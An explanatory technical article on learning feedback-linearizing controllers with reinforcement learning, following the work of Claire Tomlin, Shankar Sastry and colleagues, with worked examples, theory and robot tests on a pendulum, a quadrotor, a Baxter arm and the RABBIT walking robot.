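# Claire Tomlin's work on learning feedback linearization with reinforcement learning

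## What feedback linearization does and how a wrong model spoils it

Feedback linearization is a method for controlling machines whose equations of motion are nonlinear, such as robot arms, aircraft and walking robots. At every instant, the controller computes the force that would cancel the nonlinear part of the motion and adds the force that produces the motion the engineer wants. The machine then behaves like a linear system, which engineers have reliable tools to control. The cancellation has to be exact, so the controller needs an accurate model of the machine.

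From 2019, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to make up for inaccurate models with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve a controller by trial and error. The group included Claire Tomlin, an engineer who works on safe learning, air traffic and unmanned aircraft, and Shankar Sastry, who had worked on the same problem with older tools since the 1980s. *Feedback Linearization for Uncertain Systems via Reinforcement Learning* sets out the basic idea, which is to keep the engineer's imperfect model and learn a correction to the controller from the machine's own behavior. Tyler Westenbroek, David Fridovich-Keil and Eric Mazumdar, who are equal first authors, wrote the paper with Shreyas Arora, Valmik Prabhu, Sastry and Tomlin. It went online in October 2019 and appeared at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in 2020.

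### Canceling the nonlinear part

Control engineers call the real machine the plant. Its state x is a list of numbers that suffices to predict what happens next; for a pendulum, the angle and the angular speed. The input u is whatever the controller can choose, such as motor torques. The output y = h(x) is the quantity that should follow a desired path. Feedback linearization applies to plants with control-affine dynamics,

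ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) is the motion without any input and g(x) the effect of the input. Both can be as nonlinear as they like in x, but u enters linearly, so twice the torque has twice the effect.

Differentiating the output shows how the input acts on it. The chain rule gives ẏ = h′(x)f(x) + h′(x)g(x)u. If h′(x)g(x) is zero everywhere, u drops out of ẏ, and we differentiate again. For instance, a torque on a joint immediately changes the joint's acceleration, which is the second derivative of its angle, but not its speed or angle. The relative degree, γ, is the number of differentiations needed for u to appear, so a joint angle has relative degree two.

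The same procedure works for several outputs with equally many inputs. Westenbroek, Mazumdar and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Control for Linearizable Systems Using On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up that Tomlin also co-wrote, collect the results in one equation:

y^(γ) = b(x) + A(x)u.

The vector b(x), or drift term, is what the outputs do by themselves. The square matrix A(x) is the decoupling matrix. On a two-joint arm a torque at the shoulder also accelerates the elbow, and the off-diagonal entries of A(x) hold such cross-effects. If A(x) has an inverse at every state, the controller can apply

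u = A⁻¹(x)(−b(x) + v).

Substituting this into the equation above cancels b(x) and A(x), leaving y^(γ) = v. Each component of v, the virtual input, then drives one output through a chain of integrators. The Berkeley group learns this linearizing controller in the form u = β(x) + α(x)v, where α = A⁻¹ and β = −A⁻¹b.

The relative degree does not always exist. A course handout, *The Zero Dynamics of a Nonlinear System* (2024), defines it at a point using the input's coefficient in successive derivatives of the output. The coefficient must be zero throughout a neighborhood of the point in the earlier derivatives and nonzero at the point in the last one. If a coefficient is zero at the point but not throughout a neighborhood, it meets neither condition, and the method can't invert it there. A ball rolling on a tilting beam is the standard example.

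With y^(γ) = v in hand, tracking is a linear problem. Let y_d be the desired path and e = y − y_d the error, and take relative degree two. The tracking law

v = ÿ_d − k₁ė − k₀e

turns ÿ = v into ë + k₁ė + k₀e = 0, a damped spring whose stiffness and damping the engineer picks. With k₀ = k₁ = 4, an error that starts at 1 with no initial speed follows (1 + 2t)exp(−2t), and is below 2 percent after three seconds. The decay is the same whatever the path and wherever the machine is, which is much of the method's appeal.

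If the state has more coordinates than the differentiated outputs account for, the remaining coordinates, usually written η, can move in ways that the output does not show. Their motion while the outputs are held at zero is called the zero dynamics. Suppose a plant has one hidden coordinate obeying η̇ = η + y. A perfect controller holds y at zero, so η obeys η̇ = η and grows exponentially while the tracking error stays at zero. If the equation were η̇ = −η + y instead, η would decay to zero. A plant with stable zero dynamics is called minimum-phase. Westenbroek, Mazumdar and colleagues require the stronger property that the zero dynamics be globally exponentially stable, which keeps η bounded as long as the desired path and its derivatives are bounded. A pendulum with its angle as output has two state coordinates and relative degree two, so it has no zero dynamics.

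### A pendulum with the wrong mass and length

The dependence on the model is easiest to see with numbers. A pendulum of mass m and length l, with a motor at the pivot, obeys

ml²θ̈ = −mgl sin θ + u,

where θ is the angle from hanging straight down. Take g = 10 and let the true mass and length both be 1. Then θ̈ = −10 sin θ + u, and the right linearizing controller is u = v + 10 sin θ. The second term carries the weight and the first produces the acceleration.

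Now give the engineer a nominal model (the best available but inaccurate description of the plant) in which both mass and length are half their true values. (The Berkeley group built the same error into one of its simulated tests.) In this model ml² is 0.125 and mgl is 2.5, so the controller becomes u = 0.125v + 2.5 sin θ. On the real pendulum it produces

θ̈ = 0.125v − 7.5 sin θ

instead of θ̈ = v. The pendulum answers a command with an eighth of the acceleration, and three quarters of gravity's pull is still there.

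Under the tracking law above, with k₀ = k₁ = 4, an arm commanded to rise from hanging and hold still at the horizontal now settles only about 5.6 degrees from where it started. If commanded to balance upright, it falls, because near the top the leftover gravity term is stronger than the weakened feedback, and a small error doubles roughly every 0.3 seconds. With the right model, any positive gains would have balanced it.

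Higher gains help to a degree, and the arm can balance upright once k₀ exceeds 60. But even at k₀ = 400, a hundred times the original value, the arm stops 8.5 degrees short of the horizontal, and the controller commands a torque of about 79 at the start of the move, when holding the arm horizontal takes 10. An integral term, which accumulates the error over time, would remove the offset at a fixed target, but along a moving path the leftover term keeps changing and the integral term always lags behind it. Real motors also have limits. *Improving Input-Output Linearizing Controllers for Bipedal Robots via Reinforcement Learning* (Castañeda, Wulfman and colleagues, 2020), another paper Tomlin co-authored, lists the inability to respect input limits as a main drawback of linearizing controllers, along with the need for a precise model.

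What happened to the pendulum happens in general. If A_m and b_m are the nominal model's versions of A and b, the plant under the nominal controller obeys

y^(γ) = A A_m⁻¹ v + (b − A A_m⁻¹ b_m).

The first factor should be the identity and the bracket should be zero. An error in A affects both, because it distorts the commands and prevents exact cancellation of b, even where b_m is right.

A small term in the model can also determine whether exact cancellation is safe. Sastry (1991), in *Adaptive Control of Nonlinear Systems*, a report to the US Army Research Office, describes the Harrier, a jet that can take off vertically. When the aircraft generates a turning moment, it also produces a small sideways force. Including that force in the model introduces zero dynamics that are unstable. A more accurate model does not help, because a controller that exactly cancels the true dynamics keeps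 the outputs on their path while the hidden motion grows. Sastry's student John Hauser therefore based the controller on an approximate model instead of using exact cancellation, and guaranteed approximate tracking for a simplified version of the aircraft. The Berkeley follow-up excludes such cases by assuming that the plant and nominal model have the same relative degree and are both minimum-phase.

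### The older remedy and its singularity problem

Model-reference adaptive control addressed parameter errors long before reinforcement learning became popular. The engineer specifies an ideal response, and the controller keeps adjusting its estimates of the unknown parameters to shrink the difference between the ideal and actual responses. Sastry and Isidori (1989), in *Adaptive control of linearizable systems*, applied this to feedback linearization for minimum-phase plants, so that adaptation would make the cancellation robust. They treated only continuous time and remarked that the extension to sampled data, where a computer updates the input at intervals, was not obvious. Schwartz and Mareels (1992), in *Comments on "Adaptive control of linearizable systems"*, objected that for relative degree above one the plant must be globally Lipschitz, meaning that the steepness of its nonlinear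 terms must never exceed some fixed limit. They called this a strong requirement and gave simple examples in which the theorems fail without it.

A more practical difficulty is that the controller must invert an estimate. The adaptive controller computes u = Â⁻¹(x)(−b̂(x) + v), where the hats mark current estimates. As the estimates change, Â can become singular (lose its inverse) even though the true A never does, a problem the adaptive control literature calls "loss of controllability." With one input, this happens when Â passes through zero. Values near zero also cause trouble, since at Â = 0.01 a request for one unit of acceleration produces 100 units of torque. With two inputs, a singular matrix can lie between two invertible ones. The identity matrix and the matrix that swaps the two coordinates are both invertible, but their average, with ½ in every entry, is not. An estimate that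 moves in a straight line from one to the other is therefore singular halfway.

Robot arms show a variant of the problem. With joint angles q, mass matrix H and the remaining forces c, an arm obeys Hq̈ + c = u, so A is H⁻¹ and the controller with estimates is u = Ĥv + ĉ. Computing this torque requires no inverse. But subtract the two equations and the discrepancy that the adaptation has to work from is

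v − q̈ = Ĥ⁻¹[(H − Ĥ)q̈ + (c − ĉ)].

The inverse of the estimated mass matrix Ĥ appears again, as do the joint accelerations, which most robots do not measure. John Craig, Ping Hsu and Sastry proved in the 1980s that an adaptive scheme of this kind converges. They used projection to keep Ĥ invertible. The engineer chooses in advance a region of parameter values in which Ĥ is always invertible, and the algorithm moves the estimates back whenever an update would take them outside it.

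Projection requires the engineer to choose a region that excludes every singular estimate but contains the true parameters, which are unknown. Bayard and Wen, in *Simple Robust Control Laws for Robot Manipulators*, pointed out that this takes tight bounds on the uncertainty and a very difficult calculation, though the calculation can be done in advance. The adapted parameters are also not physical quantities such as masses and lengths, and converting them back is neither straightforward nor unique, so knowing that a link weighs between two and three kilograms does not translate directly into a region. Westenbroek, Mazumdar and colleagues add that in practice such regions require a simple parameterization of the nonlinearities, which excludes the flexible approximators, such as neural networks, that an engineer would want when the form of the error is unknown.

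Several methods avoid projection. Bayard and Wen designed adaptive laws for robot arms that need neither the inverse nor the accelerations, because they no longer multiply the feedback gains by the mass matrix. These laws rely on the particular energy structure of arms. Other researchers perturb the estimated controller slightly to keep it away from singularities, but the controller then never becomes exact and tracks less accurately. Others use high-gain feedback to drive the state onto a chosen surface, which can saturate the motors. The Berkeley researchers learn the controller's terms α and β directly, so they have no estimate of A to invert.

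### Learning from trials, and what Tomlin asks of it

Reinforcement learning needs a controller with adjustable parameters (usually called the policy), a way to run it, and a score for what happened. The algorithm changes the parameters to improve the average score. It needs no equations for the plant, so engineers call such methods model-free.

Policy gradient methods do this by adding noise. Suppose the pendulum's controller should produce an acceleration of 1, and each time it adds a small random torque to its choice. If a slightly higher torque brings the measured acceleration closer to 1 than usual, the algorithm shifts the parameters so that the controller will choose a higher torque in similar states. Averaged over many trials, these shifts point in the direction that improves the score fastest, but the estimates are very noisy. In the later doctoral dissertation *Robust Machine Learning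 for the Control of Real-world Robotic Systems*, supervised by Sastry, Westenbroek writes that sampling-based reinforcement learning has produced nearly optimal controllers for complicated robots with unknown dynamics, but judges the methods still too unreliable for practical use.

Trial and error on a real machine raises the question of what the machine may do while it learns. Tomlin (2024) wrote in the talk abstract *Safe Learning in Control* that in many robotic applications, "guarantees that constraints are satisfied throughout the learning process are paramount." A controller that becomes safe only after crashing during training does not meet this standard. The standard predates the linearization papers, both of which appeared in 2020. Robohub's *Claire J. Tomlin* (2018), the announcement of a seminar at Carnegie Mellon, has nearly the same sentence, with "specifications" for "constraints,"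 and so does Tomlin's abstract for *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2020).

Tomlin's main tool for meeting the standard is the reachable set. Let l(x) be a number that is positive while the machine is within its limits and negative outside them. For each starting state x, V(x) is the lowest value that l reaches along the trajectory under the best possible control. The safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0, from which the controller can keep the machine within its limits. A learning algorithm can experiment freely inside this set as long as a safe controller takes over at its edge. V solves a Hamilton–Jacobi partial differential equation that contains the plant's dynamics, so the uncertain model causes trouble here too. *Certified Learning of Safety Certificates* (Choi, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from Tomlin's group, replaces the unknown term with a bound computed from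 recorded trajectories. The bound never exceeds the true value, so the resulting safe set may be smaller than the true one but never includes an unsafe state. One example maps the safe combinations of airspeed and flight path angle for an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft between hover and cruise.

The linearization papers instead aim for accurate tracking under an uncertain model. Their score measures how closely the plant satisfies y^(γ) = v, and they don't restrict which states the plant may enter, either under the finished controller or under the random torques used in training. A pendulum that satisfies θ̈ = v exactly will still hit a wall if the desired path runs through one.

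## Setting up the learning problem so that its solution is the right controller

To score a controller by how closely the plant satisfies y^(γ) = v, an engineer must know which derivative of the output to measure. In the ICRA paper, Westenbroek and colleagues therefore start by assuming that the plant and the nominal model have the same relative degree for every output, throughout the region D of states where the controller must work. They consider this a mild assumption because the relative degree usually follows from first principles, as when a motor torque accelerates a joint regardless of the joint's weight.

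The assumption can still fail if the engineer overlooks a spring between a motor and the link it moves. The torque first winds up the spring, so u appears only in the fourth derivative of the link's angle. If the engineer measures the second derivative, the torque at a given moment has no effect on the measurement at that moment, and no choice of controller improves the score. Stiff springs settle quickly and matter less. The Baxter arm in the group's hardware test has springs in its joints, and the nominal model leaves them out.

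### A score that measures the distance to an unknown controller

If the relative degrees match, the plant and the model each have a linearizing controller. Call them u_p = β_p(x) + α_p(x)v and u_m = β_m(x) + α_m(x)v. The engineer can compute u_m but not u_p. The difference between the two has the same form, a function of x plus another function of x times v, so the learned controller is

û_θ(x,v) = [β_m(x) + β_θ(x)] + [α_m(x) + α_θ(x)]v.

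The subscript θ stands for the adjustable parameters, while θ on its own is still the pendulum's angle. An engineer with no model can set the nominal terms to zero and learn everything.

Under this controller the plant's output obeys y^(γ) = b_p(x) + A_p(x)û_θ(x,v). Call the right-hand side W_θ(x,v). It should equal v, so the loss is the average squared miss:

L = E‖v − W_θ(x,v)‖².

The average is over states x drawn from a distribution X on D and virtual inputs v drawn uniformly from the unit ball (the interval from −1 to 1 when there is one input). The engineer chooses X to give more weight to the parts of D where accuracy matters most. The engineer cannot calculate W_θ, because A_p and b_p are unknown. But W_θ is the derivative y^(γ) that the plant produces, so the engineer can measure it by bringing the plant to x, picking v and applying û_θ(x,v).

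The correct controller satisfies v = b_p + A_p u_p. Subtracting W_θ from both sides gives

v − W_θ(x,v) = A_p(x)[u_p(x,v) − û_θ(x,v)].

The loss is therefore a squared distance between the learned controller and the correct one, in which A_p converts each error in the input into the error it causes in the output derivative. The engineer can measure this distance without knowing the correct controller. Since A_p is invertible, the loss is zero only if the two controllers agree throughout D. If the learned controller is flexible enough, the lowest attainable loss is zero, apart from measurement noise. Knowing this minimum makes it easier to tell whether training has finished or stalled, which is hard in most reinforcement learning problems because the best attainable score is unknown.

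A controller with zero loss cancels the plant's nonlinearities exactly, so it would be the wrong controller for a plant like the Harrier.

### Why a singular estimate does no harm

The only inverse in û_θ comes from the nominal model, which the engineer can check before training. Westenbroek and colleagues can therefore let the learned α_θ pass through values where it is singular, which adaptive controllers have to avoid.

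The plant ÿ = u shows the difference. With the controller u = αv, the correct α is 1. Suppose the learner starts with the wrong sign, at α = −1. The loss (1 − α)²/3 is a parabola, so following it downhill takes α to 1, passing through α = 0, where the controller ignores v and the loss is 1/3. Now suppose the learner instead adjusts an estimate Â, starting at −1, and applies u = v/Â. The loss becomes (1 − 1/Â)²/3, which is infinite at Â = 0. Following it downhill takes Â toward minus infinity, so the learner never reaches 1.

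While α is singular, the plant does not respond to some commands. For instance, if every entry of a two-by-two α is ½, the command v = (1, −1) does not change the input. The trial scores badly, but the torque stays finite and the learner can use the result.

### When there is only one minimizer

Lemma 1 of the paper follows from the definition of the loss. If some setting of the parameters reproduces u_p, the loss at that setting is zero, which is the lowest possible value. This holds for any kind of learned controller, including a neural network, but the lemma does not show how to find the setting.

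The paper considers controllers that are linear in their parameters. The engineer chooses the basis functions β_k(x) and α_k(x) in advance, and the algorithm learns only the weight on each. W_θ is then an affine function of the weights (a constant plus a linear part), even if the basis functions are nonlinear in x. The square of an affine function is a quadratic that never curves downward, and an average of such squares never curves downward either. The learning problem is therefore convex, so every local minimum is a global one.

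A convex loss can still have a flat valley along which many settings tie for best. That happens if some combination of weights, not all zero, has no effect on the output:

Σ c_k A_p(x)β_k(x) + Σ d_k A_p(x)α_k(x)v = 0 for every x and v.

Since A_p is invertible, we can remove it. Setting v = 0 leaves Σ c_k β_k(x) = 0. If the β_k are linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of them is zero everywhere only when all the weights are zero, then every c_k is zero. The remaining sum is zero for every v, so if the α_k are also linearly independent, every d_k is zero. Therefore, when the basis functions are linearly independent, the loss curves upward in every direction and is strongly convex (Lemma 2). Theorem 1 combines the two lemmas. If the basis functions are linearly independent and some weighting of them reproduces u_p exactly, that weighting is the only minimizer, global or local.

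The pendulum from the previous section makes a small test case. Its nominal controller is 0.125v + 2.5 sin θ and the correct one is v + 10 sin θ. Let the learned terms be β = a sin θ and α = b, with two numbers a and b to learn. Here A_p = 1, so the miss is

v − W = (7.5 − a) sin θ + (0.875 − b)v.

Take θ uniform on the circle and v uniform on [−1, 1], independent of each other. The average of sin²θ is 1/2, that of v² is 1/3, and the cross term averages to zero, so

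L = (7.5 − a)²/2 + (0.875 − b)²/3.

The loss is 28.4 before learning, when a = b = 0, and is zero only at a = 7.5 and b = 0.875. With a step size of 1, gradient descent on this exact loss reaches a = 7.5 in one step and cuts the error in b to a third of its previous value at every step.

### What happens when a premise fails

If the pendulum never swings more than 0.1 radians from hanging during training, the average of sin²θ falls from 0.5 to 0.0033, and leaving gravity entirely uncorrected adds only 0.19 to the loss instead of 28. A controller with a loss of 0.01 could have an error of 1.7 in a, compared with 0.14 when the data cover the circle, and when the pendulum is horizontal, that entire error appears as torque. The same gradient descent needs about 104 steps to halve the error in a. Theorem 1 still applies, since the loss still has a single minimizer, but the loss is so flat around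 it that a little noise hides it.

The virtual inputs must also vary independently of the state. If the engineer collects data while a fixed feedback law v = −4 sin θ runs the pendulum, the miss becomes [(7.5 − a) − 4(0.875 − b)] sin θ, which is zero whenever a = 4 + 4b. The miss is therefore zero for a = 4, b = 0, but with that setting any other command produces an eighth of the requested acceleration. Westenbroek and colleagues compare their conditions on X and v to persistence of excitation, the requirement in adaptive control that the data vary enough to determine every learned parameter.

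The premise that some weighting reproduces u_p is the hardest to check, because u_p is unknown. If the pendulum's basis function is θ, measured from −π to π, instead of sin θ, the problem is still strongly convex with one minimizer, a = 2.28, but the part of the loss due to gravity falls only from 28.1 to 11.0. The correction supplies about half of the missing torque at the horizontal. Just short of upright, where the nominal controller's gravity error was nearly zero, it adds an unwanted torque of about 7.2. Training within 0.1 radians of hanging would instead give a ≈ 7.5, which is very accurate in that range but overshoots the missing torque by more than half at the horizontal. X affects how sharply the data determine the answer and, if the basis can't reproduce u_p, also determines which wrong answer training gives.

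More basis functions reduce this error. With enough of them, polynomials or radial basis functions (bumps centered at different states) can approximate any continuous controller on D arbitrarily closely. But using ten functions per state coordinate gives 10,000 combinations for a double pendulum, which has four coordinates, and 100 trillion for Baxter, which has fourteen. Even when the average loss is small, the error can be large in states that X rarely produces.

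Neural networks need far fewer parameters, but they make the loss nonconvex. If a is replaced by a product of two weights, w₁w₂, as in a network with a single linear hidden unit, the gravity part of the loss becomes (7.5 − w₁w₂)²/2, which has infinitely many minimizers. This is harmless because they all give the same controller. But the slope is also zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. For larger networks, Lemma 1 still holds, but training may not find the minimizer. The group defends using them on practical grounds, arguing that with no singularities to avoid, even an imperfect optimum can improve on the nominal controller.

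### The same argument for a stabilizing controller

The same argument works for problems other than linearization, provided that the loss can be measured in trials, is convex in the parameters, and is minimized by the desired controller. *Learning Min-norm Stabilizing Control Laws for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2020), which Tomlin did not co-write, applies it to stabilization. The paper starts from a control Lyapunov function V(x), an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and that some input can always decrease. The engineer also chooses a minimum rate of decrease σ(x). Many inputs may satisfy V̇ ≤ −σ(x), and the min-norm controller u* applies the smallest of them at each state.

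The loss averages the control effort plus a penalty for decreasing V too slowly:

L_λ = E[‖û_θ(x)‖² + λ max(0, V̇ + σ(x))],

with x uniform over the states where V is below a chosen level. Trials can measure V̇, just as they can measure y^(γ). For a controller that is linear in its parameters, V̇ is affine in those parameters, so the penalty is convex, and linearly independent basis functions make the effort term strongly convex. The recovery theorem states that if the basis can reproduce u*, then u* is the unique minimizer for every λ above some threshold. V must be a valid control Lyapunov function for the real plant, though the engineer designs it with the nominal model. In the paper's two examples V comes from linearizing coordinates, so this again amounts to knowing the relative degree.

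The paper also claims that whenever some parameter setting satisfies the decrease condition everywhere, a large enough λ forces every minimizer to satisfy it. A one-dimensional counterexample is ẋ = x³ + u for x between −1 and 1, with V = x²/2 and σ = x². The min-norm controller is u* = −x − x³. With the basis functions x and x³, any λ above 4 recovers it exactly. With x alone, the controller −kx satisfies the condition everywhere once k reaches 2, but the minimizing k stays below 2 for every finite λ (at λ = 100 it is about 1.97). When k is just below 2, the violations occur only near the ends of the interval, and their average penalty is smaller than the control effort saved. The published proof finds a separate threshold for each violating setting but doesn't show that one threshold works for all of them.

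The paper's proof of the recovery theorem uses this claim, but the theorem can be proved without it. If λ exceeds 2‖u*‖/‖∇V g‖ at every state where u* is nonzero, then u* minimizes the loss at each state. Such a λ exists as long as the ratio is bounded, as it is in the example.

In simulation, the group learned 500 weights on radial basis functions for a double pendulum whose model had half the true masses and lengths. Over 1,000 random states, the learned controller's relative error against the true min-norm controller was 0.044. For a simulated two-legged robot with twice the modeled masses, they used a neural network, which the convex theory doesn't cover. The robot fell after ten steps with the nominal controller but kept walking with the learned one, though it tracked less accurately than with a controller computed from the true dynamics. They suspect training reached only a local minimum.

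### Later methods that learn from recorded data

The identity for v − W_θ suggests a simpler way to find the linearizing controller. Any input u to the plant and the derivative y^(γ) it produces satisfy u = u_p(x, y^(γ)). Each recorded sample therefore gives the input that the correct controller would apply if v equaled the measured derivative, so ordinary regression can fit û_θ to the samples without trial and error. For the pendulum, this means fitting the torque as a weighted sum of the measured acceleration and sin θ.

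The drawback is that measurement noise biases the fit. If the acceleration varies independently of the angle and the measurement errors have the same variance as the acceleration, the fitted weight on v is half its true value. In the Berkeley loss, zero-mean errors that are independent of x and v add only a constant on average, so they don't change the minimizer.

Theorem 1 also takes the outputs as given. De Persis, Gadginmath and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback linearization through the lens of data*, learn them too. They look for coordinates in which the plant is a chain of integrators with nonlinear terms at the end, and write both the coordinates and those terms as weighted sums of library functions. The linearization condition is linear in the unknown weights, so each sample of state, input and state derivative gives linear equations, and the solution lies in the null space of the resulting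 matrix. They prove that a solution found from finitely many samples satisfies the condition over the whole region if the library contains the true functions and the samples are rich enough to distinguish the relevant functions. These two conditions correspond to the span and coverage premises of Theorem 1. The proof also requires noise-free data, including the state derivatives. In one example, the method used 100 samples from a ten-second run to recover the exact coordinates and gave zero weight to the unneeded sines, cosines and cubes.

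When the outputs are not fixed in advance, the solution is no longer unique. When De Persis and colleagues added exponentials to the library for the same plant, the null space grew to two dimensions because a second valid output became available. Goswami, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Data-Driven Deep Learning Based Feedback Linearization of Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, show that rescaling the virtual input v or adding linear feedback turns any one solution into a family of solutions. They learn the coordinates and controller with neural networks, knowing only the order of the system. They judge the result by its predicted trajectories in simulation, and have no theorem guaranteeing that the method recovers a valid solution. Because they compute v from recorded inputs, they must divide by the learned factor that multiplies v, so they force that factor to stay away from zero. The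 Berkeley method avoids the division by choosing v first.

Learning the plant and its output together can also make the problem nonconvex. In *Data driven feedback linearization of nonlinear control systems via Lie derivatives*, Lakshmi Priya and Schwung (2025) select a few terms from a library while enforcing the relative degree as a constraint. This constraint makes the problem nonconvex because it multiplies unknown output weights by unknown input weights, and they use a general-purpose numerical solver.

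In their next paper, *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian*, Lakshmi Priya and Schwung (2026) replace the library with neural networks and allow for learning errors. They conclude that the tracking error eventually stays within a bound, which is weaker than recovering the correct controller. They assume that the relative degree is known and equals the number of states, and that the learned input gain stays away from zero, because the controller divides by it. Training checks the gain only at the sampled states. The proof also relies on sufficiently large networks being able to approximate the plant well, but training may not find such an approximation. On a simulated motor with noisy training data, the leftover term in the output equation reached about 1.04. With the paper's gains and no integral term, a constant error of that size would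 shift the speed by 0.07 when the target is 1.

Other methods attach error bounds to a learned model. *Controller for Incremental Input-to-State Practical Stabilization of Partially Unknown systems* (2025) fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its uncertainty, to the unknown dynamics. The linearizing controller uses a bound on the model error, and control barrier functions are used to keep the state inside a chosen set.

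In *Physics-Informed Learning of Feedback-Linearizing Representations*, Kallinikidis, Yang and colleagues (2026) work on the opposite problem, in which the dynamics are perfectly known but the linearizing outputs are not. The outputs solve a set of partial differential equations. They approximate the solution with a sequence of neural networks, each learning one further derivative. They tested this on systems with up to eight state coordinates and bounded the tracking error in terms of the learning errors. The bound assumes that the learned change of coordinates is invertible. This held in their examples, but they do not prove that training ensures it.

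## Training on data from the machine and what the tests showed

Theorem 1 assumes the controller adjusts its input continuously, whereas a computer reads the sensors, sends a torque, and holds it for a fixed time Δt before sending the next one. In the ICRA paper, Westenbroek and colleagues replace the continuous loss with one suited to control in these fixed time steps, but the theorem does not cover the new problem.

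### What changes when the input is held

The plant ẋ = xu, with x positive and output y = x, is linear in u at any instant, so setting u = v/x gives ẏ = v. But if the computer holds u constant for Δt, the output changes by x(exp(uΔt) − 1), which is not affine in u. Starting from x = 1 with Δt = 0.5, the command v = 1 should raise the output by 0.5, but holding u = 1 raises it by 0.65. For v = −1, the output falls by only 0.39. At Δt = 0.05, the errors shrink to about 2.5 percent of the intended change.

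The inputs that would produce the right changes for v = 1, 0 and −1 are 0.81, 0 and −1.39. These don't lie on a line, so no controller of the form β(x) + α(x)v can produce all three. The lowest attainable loss is therefore above zero and unknown, so the engineer can no longer check whether training has finished by seeing how close the loss is to zero. The loss is also no longer convex. For v = 1 it is (exp(u/2) − 1.5)², which is zero at u = 0.81 but levels off at 2.25 for very negative u, where the slope is too small for gradient descent to make much progress.

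For a general plant, let ξ collect the outputs and their derivatives below the γ-th. For a single joint, these are the angle and the speed. The ideal linear system would move by

ξ_{k+1} = Āξ_k + B̄v_k

in one interval, where Āξ_k is where the outputs would end up with v = 0. The plant actually moves to Āξ_k + H(x_k, u_k), with H unknown and generally not affine in u. The loss for one interval is the squared difference,

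ℓ = ‖B̄v_k − H(x_k, u_k)‖²,

and the engineer can compute it from measurements of ξ before and after. With Δt = 0.05, a command of v = 1 should add 0.05 to a joint's speed and 0.00125 to its angle. The pendulum with the half-mass, half-length model, hanging at rest, gains only 0.00625 in speed. The loss is 0.0019, nearly all of it from the speed.

The speeds come from numerically differentiating the measured outputs, which amplifies noise. An error of 0.001 radians in one angle reading becomes an error of 0.02 in speed, which is 40% of the change the trial is supposed to detect.

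During training the controller adds random noise w to each input. For one-step trials and a controller with weights on basis functions φ(x,v), REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy gradient algorithms, changes the weights by

−s(ℓ − ℓ̄)wφ(x,v)/σ²,

where s is the step size, ℓ̄ the average loss and σ² the variance of the noise. Less noise disturbs the machine less, but it makes the estimated direction less reliable.

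Trials can also last several steps. The distribution X then determines only the starting state, and the controller determines the later ones. Changing the controller's weights changes both its accuracy at a given state and which states the plant visits. If exact cancellation is impossible, the controller can lower its total loss by moving the plant to states where the controller is already accurate. Westenbroek and colleagues write that it is not immediately clear how to extend their theorem to the multi-step problem, and they expect standard algorithms to find only a local optimum.

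### The pendulum, quadrotor and Baxter tests

The first of their three tests follows the theory most closely. The plant is a simulated double pendulum with a motor at each joint, and the nominal model uses half the true masses and lengths. The learned correction is a weighted sum of 150 radial basis functions centered at random states, so it is linear in its parameters, as Theorem 1 requires, but it can only approximate the correct controller. They trained it with REINFORCE for 500 epochs, each with 50 rollouts of 0.25 seconds.

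On a sinusoidal path, the learned controller tracked almost as well as the exact linearizing controller, while the nominal controller diverged immediately. The same learned controller gave similar results on other paths, as linearization should, since the score does not depend on a particular path.

The second test uses a simulated quadrotor with 14 state coordinates. Twelve describe its position, orientation and velocities. The other two are the thrust and its first derivative, which dynamic extension adds to the state so that the controller can command the thrust's second derivative. Without this step, thrust would affect the position's second derivative while the turning moments appeared only in the fourth, and the decoupling matrix would have no inverse.

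The group multiplied the model's mass and inertia by 0.33, 0.6 or 0.8, then trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units to learn the correction. They used PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the controller, for 2,500 epochs, each with 50 rollouts of 25 steps, or about 3.1 million steps in total. With the controller trained from the 0.6 model, the quadrotor closely followed a figure-eight and a corkscrew while turning back and forth.

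Better nominal models led to faster learning and, after the same amount of training, better controllers. The comparison covers three models of one simulated machine, all wrong in the same way, but the result makes sense because a more accurate model leaves less to learn.

The third test was on hardware, a Baxter robot arm with seven joints. The group computed the nominal controller from the manufacturer's data on masses and link lengths. Besides the unmodeled springs, the sources of error they list are possible errors in that data, numerical errors in computing A and b, and small timing errors in the robot's software. They trained a network with two layers of 128 units using PPO for 100 epochs of 1,250 rollouts. Each rollout was a single step of 0.05 seconds, so the controller could not influence later states within the rollout.

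Training took 104 minutes, the combined length of the 125,000 rollouts, so the arm spent practically no time returning to chosen starting positions. Training for the double pendulum used the same total amount of motion, but in 25,000 separate rollouts with sampled starting states. Starting each rollout from a sampled state is easy in simulation but slow on a real arm.

The group then commanded each joint to follow a square wave with a period of five seconds. The nominal controller settled well away from the targets. The learned controller greatly reduced this steady-state error but did not remove it, and the group suspects that the network was too small. Because a square wave holds each target fixed between jumps, an integral term could have removed the error, given enough time to settle. The comparison included only the nominal controller, the learned one and the ideal linear response, so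 it does not show whether learning was worth 104 minutes of motion.

Westenbroek and colleagues advise using the method to complement model-based design rather than replace it. They suggest that the engineer put the easily identified parameters into a simple nominal model and leave hard-to-model effects to the learned correction.

### A walking robot with the wrong masses

Castañeda and colleagues, including Tomlin, applied the idea to a simulation of RABBIT, a two-legged robot with five links that walks in a plane. RABBIT has four motors, at its hips and knees, and none at its feet. The motors can control four outputs, but the robot can still tip about the foot on the ground. Each footfall also changes the joint speeds abruptly. Tracking the four outputs accurately therefore does not guarantee that the robot keeps walking.

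The group added a learned term to a standard linearizing controller whose model had masses and inertias that were off by a factor of 1.5 in one test and 3 in another. Training took about 20 minutes for the smaller error and about an hour for the larger one.

To check the gait, the group recorded the robot's state once per step, always at the same point in the step. This reduces continuous walking to a map from one step to the next, called a Poincaré map. Near a steady gait, the map multiplies small deviations by a matrix, and the magnitude of its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which deviations eventually grow or shrink with each step. If it is above 1, deviations grow and the robot falls. The group found values between 0.67 and 0.83. At 0.67, a deviation shrinks to less than a tenth of its size in six steps, and at 0.83, in thirteen. These values apply only to small disturbances, so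 an engineer can't use them to determine how hard a push the robot can survive.

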